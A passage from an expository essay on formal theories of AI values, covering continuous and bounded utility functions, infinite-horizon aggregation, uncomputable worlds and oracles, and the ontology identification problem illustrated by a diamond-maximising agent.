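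Kosoy left out the proof that this resolves the paradox. Wyeth and Hutter's proof for continuous functions relies on compactness, and the same method works here if the utility function is bounded and the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the supremum over all policies. Because there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Infinitely many of those also respond in the same way to every possible first percept, and so on for every later step. The choices shared at each step make up a complete policy. For any fixed outcome of the randomness, the policies kept at later steps produce histories that agree with the new policy's history for longer and longer. By upper semicontinuity, the new policy's utility is at least the limit superior of theirs. This remains true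 after averaging over the randomness, so the new policy is optimal.

The button example shows where the argument needs the condition. If the list is "press on day 1", "press on day 2" and so on, each stage keeps the policies that wait, so the result is "never press".

Upper semicontinuity rules out the preference in the button example rather than showing how to satisfy it. If pressing is worth 1 on every day, then never pressing must be worth at least 1 too. An agent that prefers pressing to never pressing must value a press less and less as time goes on, until a very late press is hardly better than none. Kosoy saw this as an advantage because an AI deciding whether to search for a fast method of solving some class of problems would not have to know whether the search would ever succeed. It would only have to consider success before some date, because a later success would be worth too little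 to justify the search.

### Survival and justice

Kosoy's condition admits the wish that humanity never die out, which has the same form as the wish about the grain. It excludes the wish that justice eventually be done, which has the same form as the button example, and the wish for a peace that begins one day and then lasts forever. The utility function for this last wish has two kinds of jump in the limit: down as peace begins later and later, and up as peace breaks down later and later.

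These classifications depend on how the person ranks the finite cases. Someone who thinks extinction is equally bad whenever it happens has a discontinuous utility function. Someone who thinks longer survival is better might assign a utility of 1 − 1/*t* to extinction in year *t* and 1 to survival forever. That function is continuous, and a program can compute it from the history. Many people who say they want humanity to last forever would probably also prefer a million more years to a thousand, so the second function may describe them better.

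For justice, the question is whether late justice is always better than none by some fixed amount. Most people would say that justice in a thousand years is better than none, but few have considered whether the same is true of justice in 10<sup>100</sup> years. A continuous utility function could treat all dates up to then alike and let the value of justice fade to nothing afterwards. It would agree with every comparison that anyone is likely to make. But it would misrepresent the principle of people who say "better late than never", because they don't usually have a deadline in mind.

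Even when a best policy exists, an agent may have no reliable way to find it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". One of its examples amounts to a choice between two levers. In one world, each pull of the left lever has a small chance *p* of leading to a permanent good state, and each pull of the right lever has the same chance of leading to a permanent bad state. Otherwise nothing happens. In another world, the levers are swapped. An agent that always pulls the correct lever is certain to reach the good state eventually.

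The agent may practise before it chooses a policy, but until it sees a pull take effect it can only guess which world it is in. The chance of seeing an effect in *N* pulls is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, a thousand pulls give a chance of about 0.1%. Since *p* could be even smaller, no fixed amount of practice is enough. The goal of never reaching the bad state has the same problem. Yang and colleagues proved that an agent can learn a goal expressed in this logic with a guarantee only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the goal is met.

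Yang, Littman and Carbin later proved, in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), that in environments with finitely many states, an agent can with high probability learn a nearly optimal policy for any continuous utility function. The agent can ignore everything after the point where the rest of the history could change the utility only slightly. If the function is also computable, the agent needs only a finite amount of computation. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability.

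*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) shows that goals about infinite histories also become learnable if the agent is given one more piece of information about its environment. For the levers, a lower limit on *p* would be enough. If *p* is at least one in a thousand, the chance that 10,000 practice pulls all have no effect is at most about 1 in 22,000.

### Whether a theory should admit discontinuous values

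In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses the button to argue that requiring a computable utility function on complete histories is too restrictive. In Demski's version, pressing the button is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. If that is a legitimate preference, a theory of rational agents should allow it. Demski wanted the theory to cover every coherent preference, meaning one that nobody can exploit, because a narrower theory might exclude something people care about.

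Where no best policy exists, Demski would aim for a policy whose shortfall stays within some limit. No test can reliably tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so Demski would rely on people's judgement. If people watching an AI want it to stop waiting and press the button, it is not doing what they want. Such an AI could revise its expected utility from day to day without evaluating a complete history. This idea belongs to theories that attach value to propositions.

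A commenter objected that Demski had just picked an awkward description of the outcomes. If the only outcomes were "pressed" and "never pressed", a table of two numbers would be a computable utility function. Demski replied that an agent observes only whether it presses on a given day, so a model built around its observations has to include the separate days. Demski also suggested adding a quality to each day, so that the agent cares about both the button and how the days go. The two-outcome description also does not remove the difficulty, because something still has to determine which outcome a given history belongs to.

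Kosoy doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, arguing that theorists do not yet understand the computable case well and should not generalise for the sake of generalising. Kosoy also pointed out that discontinuous utility functions may have no best policy, and called them strange and poorly motivated. Kosoy treated what ideal agents can want as a separate question from what people want, because people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time.

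Kosoy's points are good reasons for a theorist to start with continuous functions, but they don't show that a person who wants justice to be done eventually, with no deadline, is confused. Like the wish about the grain, this wish is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and if some worlds have no best policy, that is due to those worlds as much as to the preference. But Demski's example is artificial, and a continuous function can imitate it up to any chosen date. The case for discontinuous human values therefore rests on general principles that people endorse, since none of their particular choices could reveal such a value.

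### Value without an upper limit

All the utilities so far have had a highest possible value. Many people think more thriving lives are always better, so that doubling the number of thriving villages doubles the value of a world, however many there already are. De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that this view conflicts with the universal prior.

De Blanc considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower bound on each. The agent's utility function is "computably unbounded from above", meaning that some program, given any number *m*, can find a beginning of a history that guarantees a utility of at least *m*. The expected utility of any policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the function is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is always undefined, and the agent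 has no basis for comparing policies.

The reason is that a short program can describe a vast number. Suppose that a program needs 30 bits to run 10 villages, and ten more bits each time it raises 10 to the power of the previous number:

| Villages | Program length | Weight × villages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 bits | 0.00000001 |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 40 bits | 0.009 |
| 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> | 50 bits | a number with almost ten billion digits |

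Each row has about a thousandth of the weight of the one above, but the payoffs grow so much faster than the weights shrink that the sum has no limit.

A prior that fell more steeply could keep this series finite, but de Blanc's proof covers every prior with computable lower bounds. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number output by any of the first *n* programs in some list. No computable function stays above *B*. If a computable function *f* did, a program could compute *f* at its own position in the list and output a larger number, a contradiction.

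For each *n*, a program that outputs *B*(*n*) can be extended to find a beginning of a history that guarantees utility of at least *B*(*n*) and show it to the agent. The added instructions are the same for every *n*, so the weight of the resulting environment has a lower bound computable from *n*. Since *B* outgrows every computable function, *B*(*n*) multiplied by the weight is at least 1 for infinitely many *n*. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot be finite.

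The environments in the proof start by repeating everything the agent has already observed, so experience never rules them out. They also ignore the agent's actions, so every policy has the same problem. De Blanc thought the most questionable assumption was that the utility function takes perceptions as its input, and compared it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. Dropping that assumption doesn't solve the problem, because if a person values the number of thriving villages that a program runs, a short program can calculate an enormous number and then run that many villages.

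In the common setting where each step of a history is one of finitely many symbols, premise 3 already excludes unbounded values. A computable utility function on such histories is continuous, so by compactness there is a single length *n* such that the first *n* symbols of any history determine its utility to within 1. There are only finitely many beginnings of that length, so the utility function is bounded. De Blanc's theorem doesn't require the utility function to be computable, so it also applies to people whose unbounded values fail premise 3.

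### The case for bounded utility

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on LessWrong, gives a further argument that doesn't depend on the universal prior. It derives a contradiction from unbounded utilities and a principle of dominance, under which improving every part of a gamble improves the whole. Suppose one gamble gives 3 thriving villages with probability 1/2, 9 with probability 1/4, 27 with probability 1/8, and so on. A second gamble replaces each prize with a fair coin toss that gives three times as many villages or none. Someone who values villages in proportion to their number prefers each replacement, because a 1/2 chance of 27 villages is better than 9 for certain. By dominance, the second gamble is better than the first.

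Like the old gamble, the new one gives 9 villages with probability 1/4, 27 with probability 1/8, and so on, but with the remaining probability of 1/2 it gives none instead of 3. The new gamble is therefore worse, which is a contradiction.

One reply is to reject gambles like this. A commenter on the post thought that unbounded utilities are acceptable as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely, and noted that a mixture of finitely many acceptable gambles is still acceptable. An agent that takes this view has to give up the universal prior and anything similar, because De Blanc's theorem shows that such priors don't make the extreme events unlikely enough. The post's author thought that people's actual beliefs have the same problem, since a universe with an unimaginably larger population than ours may need only a slightly longer description.

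The author preferred to give up unbounded utility. On this view, a universe of 10<sup>30</sup> people might matter twice as much as one of 10<sup>20</sup>, or hardly any more, but not ten billion times as much. Each life then counts for less in a larger universe, which another participant found counterintuitive. The importance of saving Ana's village also depends on how many villages are thriving in distant galaxies whose inhabitants will never interact with Ana.

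If the weights on programs measure how much a person cares about each world, the person can also keep counting villages without limit, and the sum is still finite as long as the weights fall faster than the number of villages grows. But the weights must then depend on how much value each program contains, so program length alone can't determine them.

### Endless good days

Limiting the value of a single day does not determine how to add up infinitely many days. Suppose each good day has a value of 1 and each bad day has a value of 0. Every second day is good in world A, and every third day is good in world B. The total value is infinite in both worlds, and their good days can be paired one-to-one in order. Yet A seems better, because after 600 days it has had 300 good days and B has had only 200.

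Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, lists three ways to make this comparison precise. The first is to compare the long-run average value per day, which is 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B. Under the second, the overtaking criterion, a world is better if its running total gets ahead and stays ahead by some margin. The third, the patient limit, multiplies the value of day *t* by δ<sup>*t*</sup>, where δ is slightly less than 1, and a world is better if its total is higher for every δ close enough to 1. All three rank A above B.

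The patient limit, long-run averages and the overtaking criterion do not always agree. Suppose the odd days are good in one world and the even days are good in another. The patient limit ranks the first world higher, because each good day comes one day earlier. Long-run averages and the overtaking criterion do not rank either world above the other. A single extra good day also makes no difference to a long-run average, because its effect shrinks to zero over time. Each of the three rules leaves many pairs of worlds unranked.

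Economists have asked whether any complete ranking of worlds could satisfy two principles that most people find hard to reject. Under the Pareto principle, one world is better than another if it is at least as good on every day and better on some day. Under equal treatment, swapping the values of two days makes no difference. Equal treatment covers only finitely many swaps, because unlimited reordering would conflict with Pareto. Changing one bad day in world A to a good one makes the world better, but both versions have infinitely many good and bad days, so either could be rearranged into the other and the two would have to rank equally.

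*Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) proved that no real-valued utility function satisfies both principles, not even a discontinuous one. For worlds made up of good and bad days, a proof goes as follows. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign them to the days in order. For every real number *r* between 0 and 1, let *W*<sub>*r*</sub> be the world whose good days are those with fractions below *r*. Improve *W*<sub>*r*</sub> by making its first bad day good. By Pareto, the improved world has a higher utility, so there is a gap between the two utilities.

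For any larger number *s*, infinitely many days are good in *W*<sub>*s*</sub> and bad in *W*<sub>*r*</sub>. If the day added to *W*<sub>*r*</sub> is not good in *W*<sub>*s*</sub>, we can swap it with one of these days. Every good day in the improved *W*<sub>*r*</sub> is then also good in *W*<sub>*s*</sub>, and *W*<sub>*s*</sub> has other good days too, so it gets a higher number than both the original and the improved *W*<sub>*r*</sub>. The gaps for different real numbers therefore never overlap, so each gap contains a fraction that lies in no other gap. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

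*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proved that no real-valued function preserves the rankings of the overtaking criterion either.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. Zame showed that the proof needs something of this kind. A weaker axiom, which allows choices one after another, is enough for almost all of economics and classical analysis, but it is not enough to prove or disprove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a complete ranking and prove that it satisfies both principles.

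Zame also claimed that any such ranking would treat almost all pairs of worlds as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen disproved this in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* by showing that some such rankings strictly order almost every pair. Zame's other theorems stand. Greinecker and Nielsen also mention a similar result by Luc Lauwers from 2010, that any such ranking yields a "non-Ramsey set". This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it.

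Someone who ranks all infinite histories by these two principles therefore cannot meet premise 1, because no real-valued utility function can represent their ranking.

The result changes if premise 4 is true and every world is computable. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, so one can list all the histories that programs generate without outside input. Taking each history in turn, one can fit it into the ranking in a way that respects both principles and give it a fraction between those of its neighbours. This produces a real-valued utility function. The function is artificial, because every comparison that the principles leave open depends on the order of the list. The principles leave open how A compares with B, so the function might even rank B above A. The method also fails if the agent has to consider every possible infinite series of coin flips, since no list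 contains them all.

No program can compute such a utility function, for the same reason as with the button. Equal treatment implies that a history with a single good day has the same value whenever that day comes, and Pareto implies that this value is higher than that of a history with no good days. As the good day moves further into the future, the histories approach the one with no good days, but the utility stays the same and drops only at the limit. So anyone who accepts both principles has discontinuous values.

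### Discounting

The usual way out is to give later days less weight. A discounted utility function has the form

$$U=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t}u_t$$

where *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is the value of day *t* and δ is between 0 and 1. If the daily values are bounded and a program can compute them and δ, then *U* is bounded, continuous and computable. It also ranks A above B for every δ. With δ = 0.9, world A is worth about 4.26 and world B about 2.69.

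Discounting satisfies Pareto but violates equal treatment. At a rate of 1% a year, a life today counts as much as about 23,000 equally good lives a thousand years from now. Zame cites the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that when people live does not affect the value of their happiness, and Frank Ramsey, who attributed the preference for earlier generations to a weakness of the imagination.

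Some people discount the future because it may never come. If there is a 1% chance of extinction every year, the expected value of a life in a thousand years is lower, but this discount comes from the person's beliefs, and their utility function still treats all times equally. Under the universal prior, this uncertainty doesn't make the expected total value finite, because a program that runs a thriving village forever has a fixed positive weight, and the undiscounted value of its history is infinite.

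Discounts need not be exponential. Kosoy notes that people usually choose the exponential form because it treats every starting date alike, and that this matters less when every history has a definite beginning. A discount such as 1/*t*<sup>2</sup> also gives a finite total and falls much more slowly in the long run. If *t* counts days from the beginning of the history, the weight on each day stays fixed as time passes, so the agent's later preferences don't conflict with its earlier ones.

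Kosoy also found that the universal prior weakens any discount. If one program generates a history, a slightly longer one generates the same history from day *t* onwards. The extra length is roughly the number of bits needed to specify *t*, which is small for a day such as 10<sup>100</sup>. An agent that cares only about the first days of each history still cares about the distant future, because the distant future of one history is the beginning of another. Kosoy thought that the resulting weights fall more slowly than any computable discount with a finite total. Days that are easy to specify still get more weight than others.

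A person who believes in treating generations equally can also give the same weight to every day for the next 10<sup>100</sup> years and let the weights decline only after that. The utility function is then computable, and it gives equal treatment to all generations that people could realistically affect. But the weights have to start falling at some point, and the person's values don't determine when.

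## Worlds that no program computes

Dai said that an ordering of lists of execution histories could represent any conceivable preference, except preferences about universes that no program computes. This exception is harmless if premise 4 is true, and every world that matters to people is computable. Dai had doubted this for years, because people can imagine uncomputable worlds and could find evidence that they live in one.

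### The aliens' box

In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), Dai imagines that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and explains that some laws of physics are not computable. The aliens offer to sell halting oracles, black boxes that correctly answer whether any given program ever stops. Each box takes one question an hour, and nobody may open it. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it, so many people are ready to buy.

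The AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses the universal prior, which covers only worlds that programs compute, and no program can do what the aliens claim the box does. The AI therefore gives the claim a probability of zero and attributes the sample's record to chance. No evidence can raise that probability, because updating zero always gives zero. Dai argues that people, by contrast, would start out sceptical but would be persuaded by enough correct answers.

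The AI has a better explanation than chance for the box's correct answers, because a program can imitate the box for a long time. Suppose the scientists work through a list of a million programs. An imitation that contains the number of programs on the list that halt can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and then answer that the rest never will. This number takes only 20 bits to write down, while a million lucky guesses would take a million bits. The AI would therefore learn to expect mostly correct answers. But it would remain certain that the box will eventually give a wrong answer or none at all, because no program answers every halting question correctly.

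An agent that considers only programs can't act on a preference for something that no program computes. Suppose Ana would give a year's grain for her village to own a box that is never wrong, and an agent assigns a utility of 1 to histories that contain such a box and 0 to the rest. No program computes a history with the box in it, so every program the agent considers has a utility of 0, and the agent would trade the real box for a loaf of bread. Raising the utility of the box would make no difference. An agent using updateless decision theory has the same problem, since none of the histories on its list contains the box.

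### Richer classes of worlds

One repair is to base the prior on oracle machines, which are Turing machines that can consult a halting oracle at any step. This prior gives the aliens' claim a positive probability, so the agent can come to believe it and value Ana's box. However, the proof that no program solves the halting problem also works for oracle machines, so no oracle machine can determine, for every oracle machine, whether it halts. If the aliens came back with a box that could, the agent would again give their claim a probability of zero. Dai observes that the same problem arises whatever type of computer the prior is based on.

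Dai had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by measuring complexity in the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can define nearly everything they study. In an alphabet of *n* symbols, each description of length *l* adds *n*<sup>−*l*</sup> to the weight of the object it describes. This covers both of the aliens' boxes, but the weights are even harder to find out. A commenter on Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that the description should add to the weight of whichever number is correct, even if nobody can tell which one that is.

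Some devices have no description in set theory either. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, we could use the definition to build a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. A device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory therefore has no finite description in that language, and Dai's prior gives it zero weight.

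A commenter objected that such a device is impossible, because someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this question. Dai replied that the device answers questions in only one fixed language. Describing the universe that contains the device takes a richer language, so nobody can ask it that question.

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) gives a second argument, which doesn't depend on any particular language. Berry's paradox concerns phrases such as "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", which seems to define that number in fewer than twenty words. Dai takes any probability distribution *P* and the first object *x* to which *P* gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Since this description of *x* is short, a prior that favours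 short descriptions should make *x* far more probable than *P* does, so *P* is not universal.

Commenters on the 2012 post objected that nobody can use this description to compute *x*, and that it contains a description of *P*, which might be very long. Dai replied to the first objection that uncomputable physics might let someone build a machine that finds *x* and shows it to us. The second objection does not affect another version of the argument, which Dai gave when Abram Demski asked whether the paradox needed the assumption about description length. One distribution dominates another if it gives every object at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The universal prior dominates every computable distribution. For any *P*, Dai defines a rival that gives a probability of 1/3<sup>*n*</sup> to the first object whose probability under *P* is below 1/3↑↑↑*n*.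 The ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as *n* grows, so *P* does not dominate the rival. The length of *P*'s description does not matter here because it stays the same for every *n*.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reaches a similar conclusion about methods of prediction. Sterkenburg shows that no computable method does as well as every other computable method, and that the same is true of the class of methods at every higher level that oracles make possible.

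These arguments rule out a single format for every value anyone could have. A particular person's values may still fit some format. Ana's wish for a perfect box, for example, needs only the first level of oracles. But a theorist who chooses a class of worlds before knowing what people want may leave out something they care about.

### Using the answers as data

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai in 2009 that the universal prior need not assume a computable universe. Its purpose is to predict at least as well as any computable method, and human reasoning about uncomputable things is presumably such a method. The proof is short. Let μ be any computable method, *w* its weight in the prior, and *x* any sequence of observations. The prior's probability ξ(*x*) is at least *w* μ(*x*), because μ is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms gives

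$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 \mu(x)-\log_2 w$$

The left side is the prior's total loss, a standard measure of how badly it predicted. The total loss of a method with weight 2<sup>−100</sup> can therefore be at most 100 bits lower than the prior's. This holds for sequences of any length, including those that no program computes.

A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* applied this to the aliens' box by describing a predictor that uses the box's answers. If the box answers that a program never halts, the predictor predicts that the program will keep running. If the box answers that the program halts, the predictor assigns a small chance of stopping at each step. It combines these predictions with a fallback method in case the box is a fraud. The predictor is computable because it takes the answers as data and doesn't have to work them out. The bound implies that an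 agent with the universal prior will learn to predict about as well, so the agent can benefit from the box without ever giving any probability to the claim that the box is genuine.

Dai accepted that a computable person could not predict better than the universal prior, as long as the person had to state computable probabilities. But he argued that good predictions don't guarantee good decisions. In his first example, an opponent with an uncomputable device always chose whichever symbol had a lower probability under the prior. Yudkowsky pointed out that the prior's probabilities would then approach 50%, so its losses would hardly exceed those of a method that treated each symbol as a coin toss.

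Dai's next example is a betting game with no opponent. It uses the busy beaver number BB(*n*), the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with *n* states can print before stopping. BB(*n*) grows faster than any computable function. Players bet on the symbols of a sequence made up of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, and so on. A bet on 0 pays 1 if correct, and a bet on 1 always pays 2<sup>−100</sup>. Someone who knows the rule should bet on 1 after the first few blocks, since the zeros are so rare that the tiny payments add up to more than bets on 0 would win.

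An agent with the universal prior gives extra probability to a 0 at places that are easy to specify, for example when a block reaches twice the length of the last one. Wherever that probability exceeds 2<sup>−100</sup>, the agent bets on 0, and in later blocks these bets are always wrong. It makes these mistakes in every block, so its total loss compared with the person has no limit.

Each mistake costs almost nothing, and the person has the advantage of knowing the rule, so the game is only weak evidence that the universal prior would do badly in practice. But it does show that a person can act sensibly on uncomputable beliefs. Nobody can calculate the expected payoff of betting on 0 in a given round, but a person can prove that always betting on 1 is the better policy. Similarly, someone could have values about uncomputable worlds and use proofs to choose between options without computing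 the utility of either.

### Whether anyone could test the claim

Vanessa Kosoy defended computable worlds against Dai in the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. A computable agent can reason about uncomputable worlds only through proofs in some formal theory, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the box agrees with every proof that anyone finds, Kosoy argued, the simplest hypothesis is that it searches for ZFC proofs. The search would never end on some questions, but Kosoy would rather allow worlds that get stuck than uncomputable ones.

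Dai asked about a box that always answers within a fixed time, even when the question is one that ZFC cannot settle. Kosoy suggested that such a box might run on a stronger theory. Dai replied that every such theory leaves some questions open, so a long enough series of answers would rule out every simple theory. Kosoy answered that nobody could tell which questions an unknown theory leaves open. Kosoy later called this the wrong angle and offered a theorem instead.

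An infinite sequence *x* of 0s and 1s is testable, in Kosoy's sense, if some program reads any infinite sequence *y* and outputs probabilities that approach 1 if *y* is *x* and 0 if it is not. Kosoy stated that every testable sequence is computable and offered to spell out the proof. A proof follows.

1. For each number *N*, let *C*<sub>*N*</sub> be the set of sequences whose probabilities are all at least 1/2 from step *N* onwards. The probabilities for *x* approach 1, so *x* belongs to *C*<sub>*N*</sub> for some *N*. For every other sequence they approach 0, so *x* is the only member.
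2. If *y* is not in *C*<sub>*N*</sub>, one of its probabilities from step *N* onwards is below 1/2. The program can confirm this after reading finitely many symbols of *y*, so every sequence with the same beginning is also outside *C*<sub>*N*</sub>. A search can list all such beginnings.
3. Suppose *x* starts with 1. Then every sequence that starts with 0 is outside *C*<sub>*N*</sub>, so the listed beginnings cover all of them. By compactness, finitely many beginnings are enough, so the search eventually finds that it has ruled out 0 as the first symbol. In the same way, it can rule out all but one of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities for the first *k* symbols. What remains is the beginning of *x*, so a program that contains *N* and the test can compute *x*.

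No program can compute the correct answers to all halting questions, so no such test can establish that the aliens' box is genuine. A box might be right about every program except one that runs forever, which it says will halt. Nobody could catch this mistake by watching the program, because however long it has run, it might still halt later.

However, this definition of "testable" is stricter than a reasoner needs, because it requires the test to reject every other sequence, while a reasoner only needs to rule out the alternatives it gives some weight to. If those are all boxes whose answers a program could compute, a simple test is enough. The reasoner goes through a list of all programs and asks the box whether each one would stop and print 0 if it received its own text as input. To turn this into a halting question, the reasoner modifies the program so that it runs forever instead of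 printing anything other than 0. Meanwhile, it runs the original programs on their own text and rejects the box if one of them stops and contradicts the box's answer.

A genuine oracle always passes, but every computable imitation fails, for much the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. Some program on the list computes what the imitation would answer about that very program and does the opposite, printing 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The program stops, so observers can detect the mistake. They can therefore eventually reject every computable imitation, though they can't distinguish a genuine oracle from every box with undetectable mistakes.

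The same dispute arises about constants of nature. If a physical constant were uncomputable, measuring it ever more precisely would produce an endless sequence of digits that no program can produce. *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* reports David Deutsch's view that testing for this is hopeless, because any experiment produces finitely many digits and some program can print them. The paper considers a strategy based on work by Thomas Cover, who studied a coin whose chance of heads is one of a countable list of numbers. Cover's test compares the observed frequency of heads with the numbers on the list, using a margin that shrinks as the number of tosses grows. With probability 1, the test makes only finitely many mistakes, but it never shows that the last mistake has been made.

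If a prior gives uncomputable worlds a probability of zero, no such evidence can change that. Dai wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built this assumption permanently into an AI. Kosoy replied that some loss seems inevitable when people turn informal reasoning into fixed assumptions. Dai agreed, but thought the standard should still be higher, since many mathematicians seem to believe that the uncomputable objects they study are real.

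### Accurate predictions and wrong values

An agent can predict its observations well in a world outside its class of programs, but it may still value that world wrongly. The agent favors programs that reproduce its observations, and its utility function then evaluates everything that happens in those programs. If the real world is not one of them, the agent evaluates only programs that may match the real world in every observation so far but differ from it in the things the agent cares about.

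Suppose an agent has enough medicine for one of two villages. Ten people live in the near village. A hundred people live in the far village, and their brains rely on a process that no program computes. The agent hears the far villagers only by radio. It wants to heal as many people as possible, and it doesn't count machines that imitate voices. Two programs fit its observations:

| | Weight | People healed in the near village | People healed in the far village |
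|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | not in the class | 10 | 100 |
| Program A: a machine produces the voices from a stored list | 0.95 | 10 | 0 |
| Program B: people with ordinary brains consult a stored list | 0.05 | 10 | 100 |

The agent expects to heal 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5 people in the far village, so it sends the medicine to the near village and heals 10 people instead of 100. Whenever the real villagers do something uncomputable, both programs need a longer list, and their relative weights stay the same. The agent could still predict the radio broadcasts equally well with either program.

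Computable worlds can also mislead an agent about what it can't observe, as in the sealed room. In that example, different weights could favour the true program, but here none of the programs describes the real world exactly. Program B is wrong about the villagers' brains but right about how many people there are, so the agent would make the right choice if it favoured B. The universal prior favours A instead, because A takes fewer instructions.

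Accurate predictions are enough for some utility functions but not for others. If the utility function is continuous and depends only on percepts, an agent that correctly predicts a long stretch of its future also knows the utility of that future to within a small margin. Suppose Ana values each correct answer from the box but gives later answers less and less weight. An agent that expects the box to be right for a very long time values it at almost its full worth. If Ana only wants a box that is never wrong, the agent values the same box at zero, however well it predicts the answers.

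### Agents smaller than their world

A physical agent faces the same difficulty even if its universe is computable. A computer inside the universe generally can't simulate all of it, including itself, in full detail and in time to act. The agent has to use smaller and faster programs, so the real world is again missing from the class of worlds it can evaluate.

Such an agent also loses the guarantee that it will learn to predict any computable world. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any computable prediction method, a program can run the method and, at each step, output a symbol to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. An agent that approximates the universal prior has the same problem, because it has to stop calculating at some point and act on its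 current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the agent's method is computable, so there is a computable sequence it never learns to predict.

Ordinary scientific models show the effect on values. A health office might forecast hospital admissions with a program that tracks only how many people are healthy, infected or recovered. The forecasts can be excellent, but the program contains no patients, so a utility function defined over people would have nothing in it to evaluate. The staff know what the number of infected people refers to, but that knowledge is not in the program, and supplying it is part of what premise 5 requires.

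Recording more detail helps only if it is the right detail. Recording patients' ages would probably improve the forecasts, since older patients need a hospital more often. Recording their pain might not, if doctors admit people for other reasons. An office that adds only what improves its forecasts would then include age and leave out pain, although the patients may care far more about pain.

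## Finding what people care about inside a program

The staff of the health office know that one number in their forecasting program stands for infected people. A utility function over execution histories has to contain this kind of knowledge itself, because its input is a record of a machine's states, while people care about things like health, money and friendship.

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asks how anyone could measure flourishing humans or efficient flight patterns given only a Turing machine and a list of an agent's actions and observations. An ontology is the set of objects and states an agent uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what values stated in an old ontology refer to in a new one. Premise 5 is true only if this problem can be solved for every world program.

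### The diamond maximiser

To avoid disputes about what humans value, Soares considers the much simpler goal of making as much diamond as possible. Every carbon atom in diamond bonds to four other carbon atoms, so the agent's score is the number of carbon atoms bonded this way, added up over time. Even this goal refers to atoms, while a Turing machine's record consists of symbols on a tape.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up to discuss AI safety, works through an attempt to build such an agent. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of indivisible atoms. In every simulation, the number 6 stands for a carbon atom, and each atom has a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function measures diamond by counting the 6s whose lists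 consist of exactly four other 6s.

In our universe, atoms consist of smaller particles that obey quantum mechanics, so all the agent's hypotheses are false. One of them still fits its observations. In this hypothesis, an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees through its camera. The diamonds we would recognise are only data in that computer, so they add nothing to the agent's utility. The agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe around the computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

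Allowing more hypotheses removes the false belief, but the agent can still fail. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines an agent that replaces its atomic model with a nuclear one, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons. The agent's rule for finding atoms might find none in the new model. Every outcome there would have the same utility, so the agent's choices would depend entirely on the small remaining chance that atoms are indivisible. Suppose that chance is one in a million. The agent would choose a plan that makes one diamond if atoms are indivisible, with an expected utility of 0.000001, over a plan that makes a billion diamonds in the nuclear world, with an expected utility of 0.

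As Arbital points out, an agent behaves the same way whether it gives all universes made of quarks a probability of zero or gives them all the same utility. In the previous section, an agent traded a genuine halting oracle for a loaf of bread because its prior excluded every world containing such an oracle. A prior that covers all programs doesn't exclude the nuclear world, but the agent still ignores the diamonds there if its utility function can't find them. Defining utility on all programs therefore moves the problem of recognising diamond from the agent's beliefs to its utility function.

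### Recognising diamond in an arbitrary program

If every run of every program contains a definite amount of diamond, then there is a function that maps each run to that amount. The function has to cover every possible physics and every way of writing that physics as a program. In the village example from the first section, a similar function for welfare would have to find Ana's welfare both in the program that stores it directly and in the one that stores only a sum and a difference.

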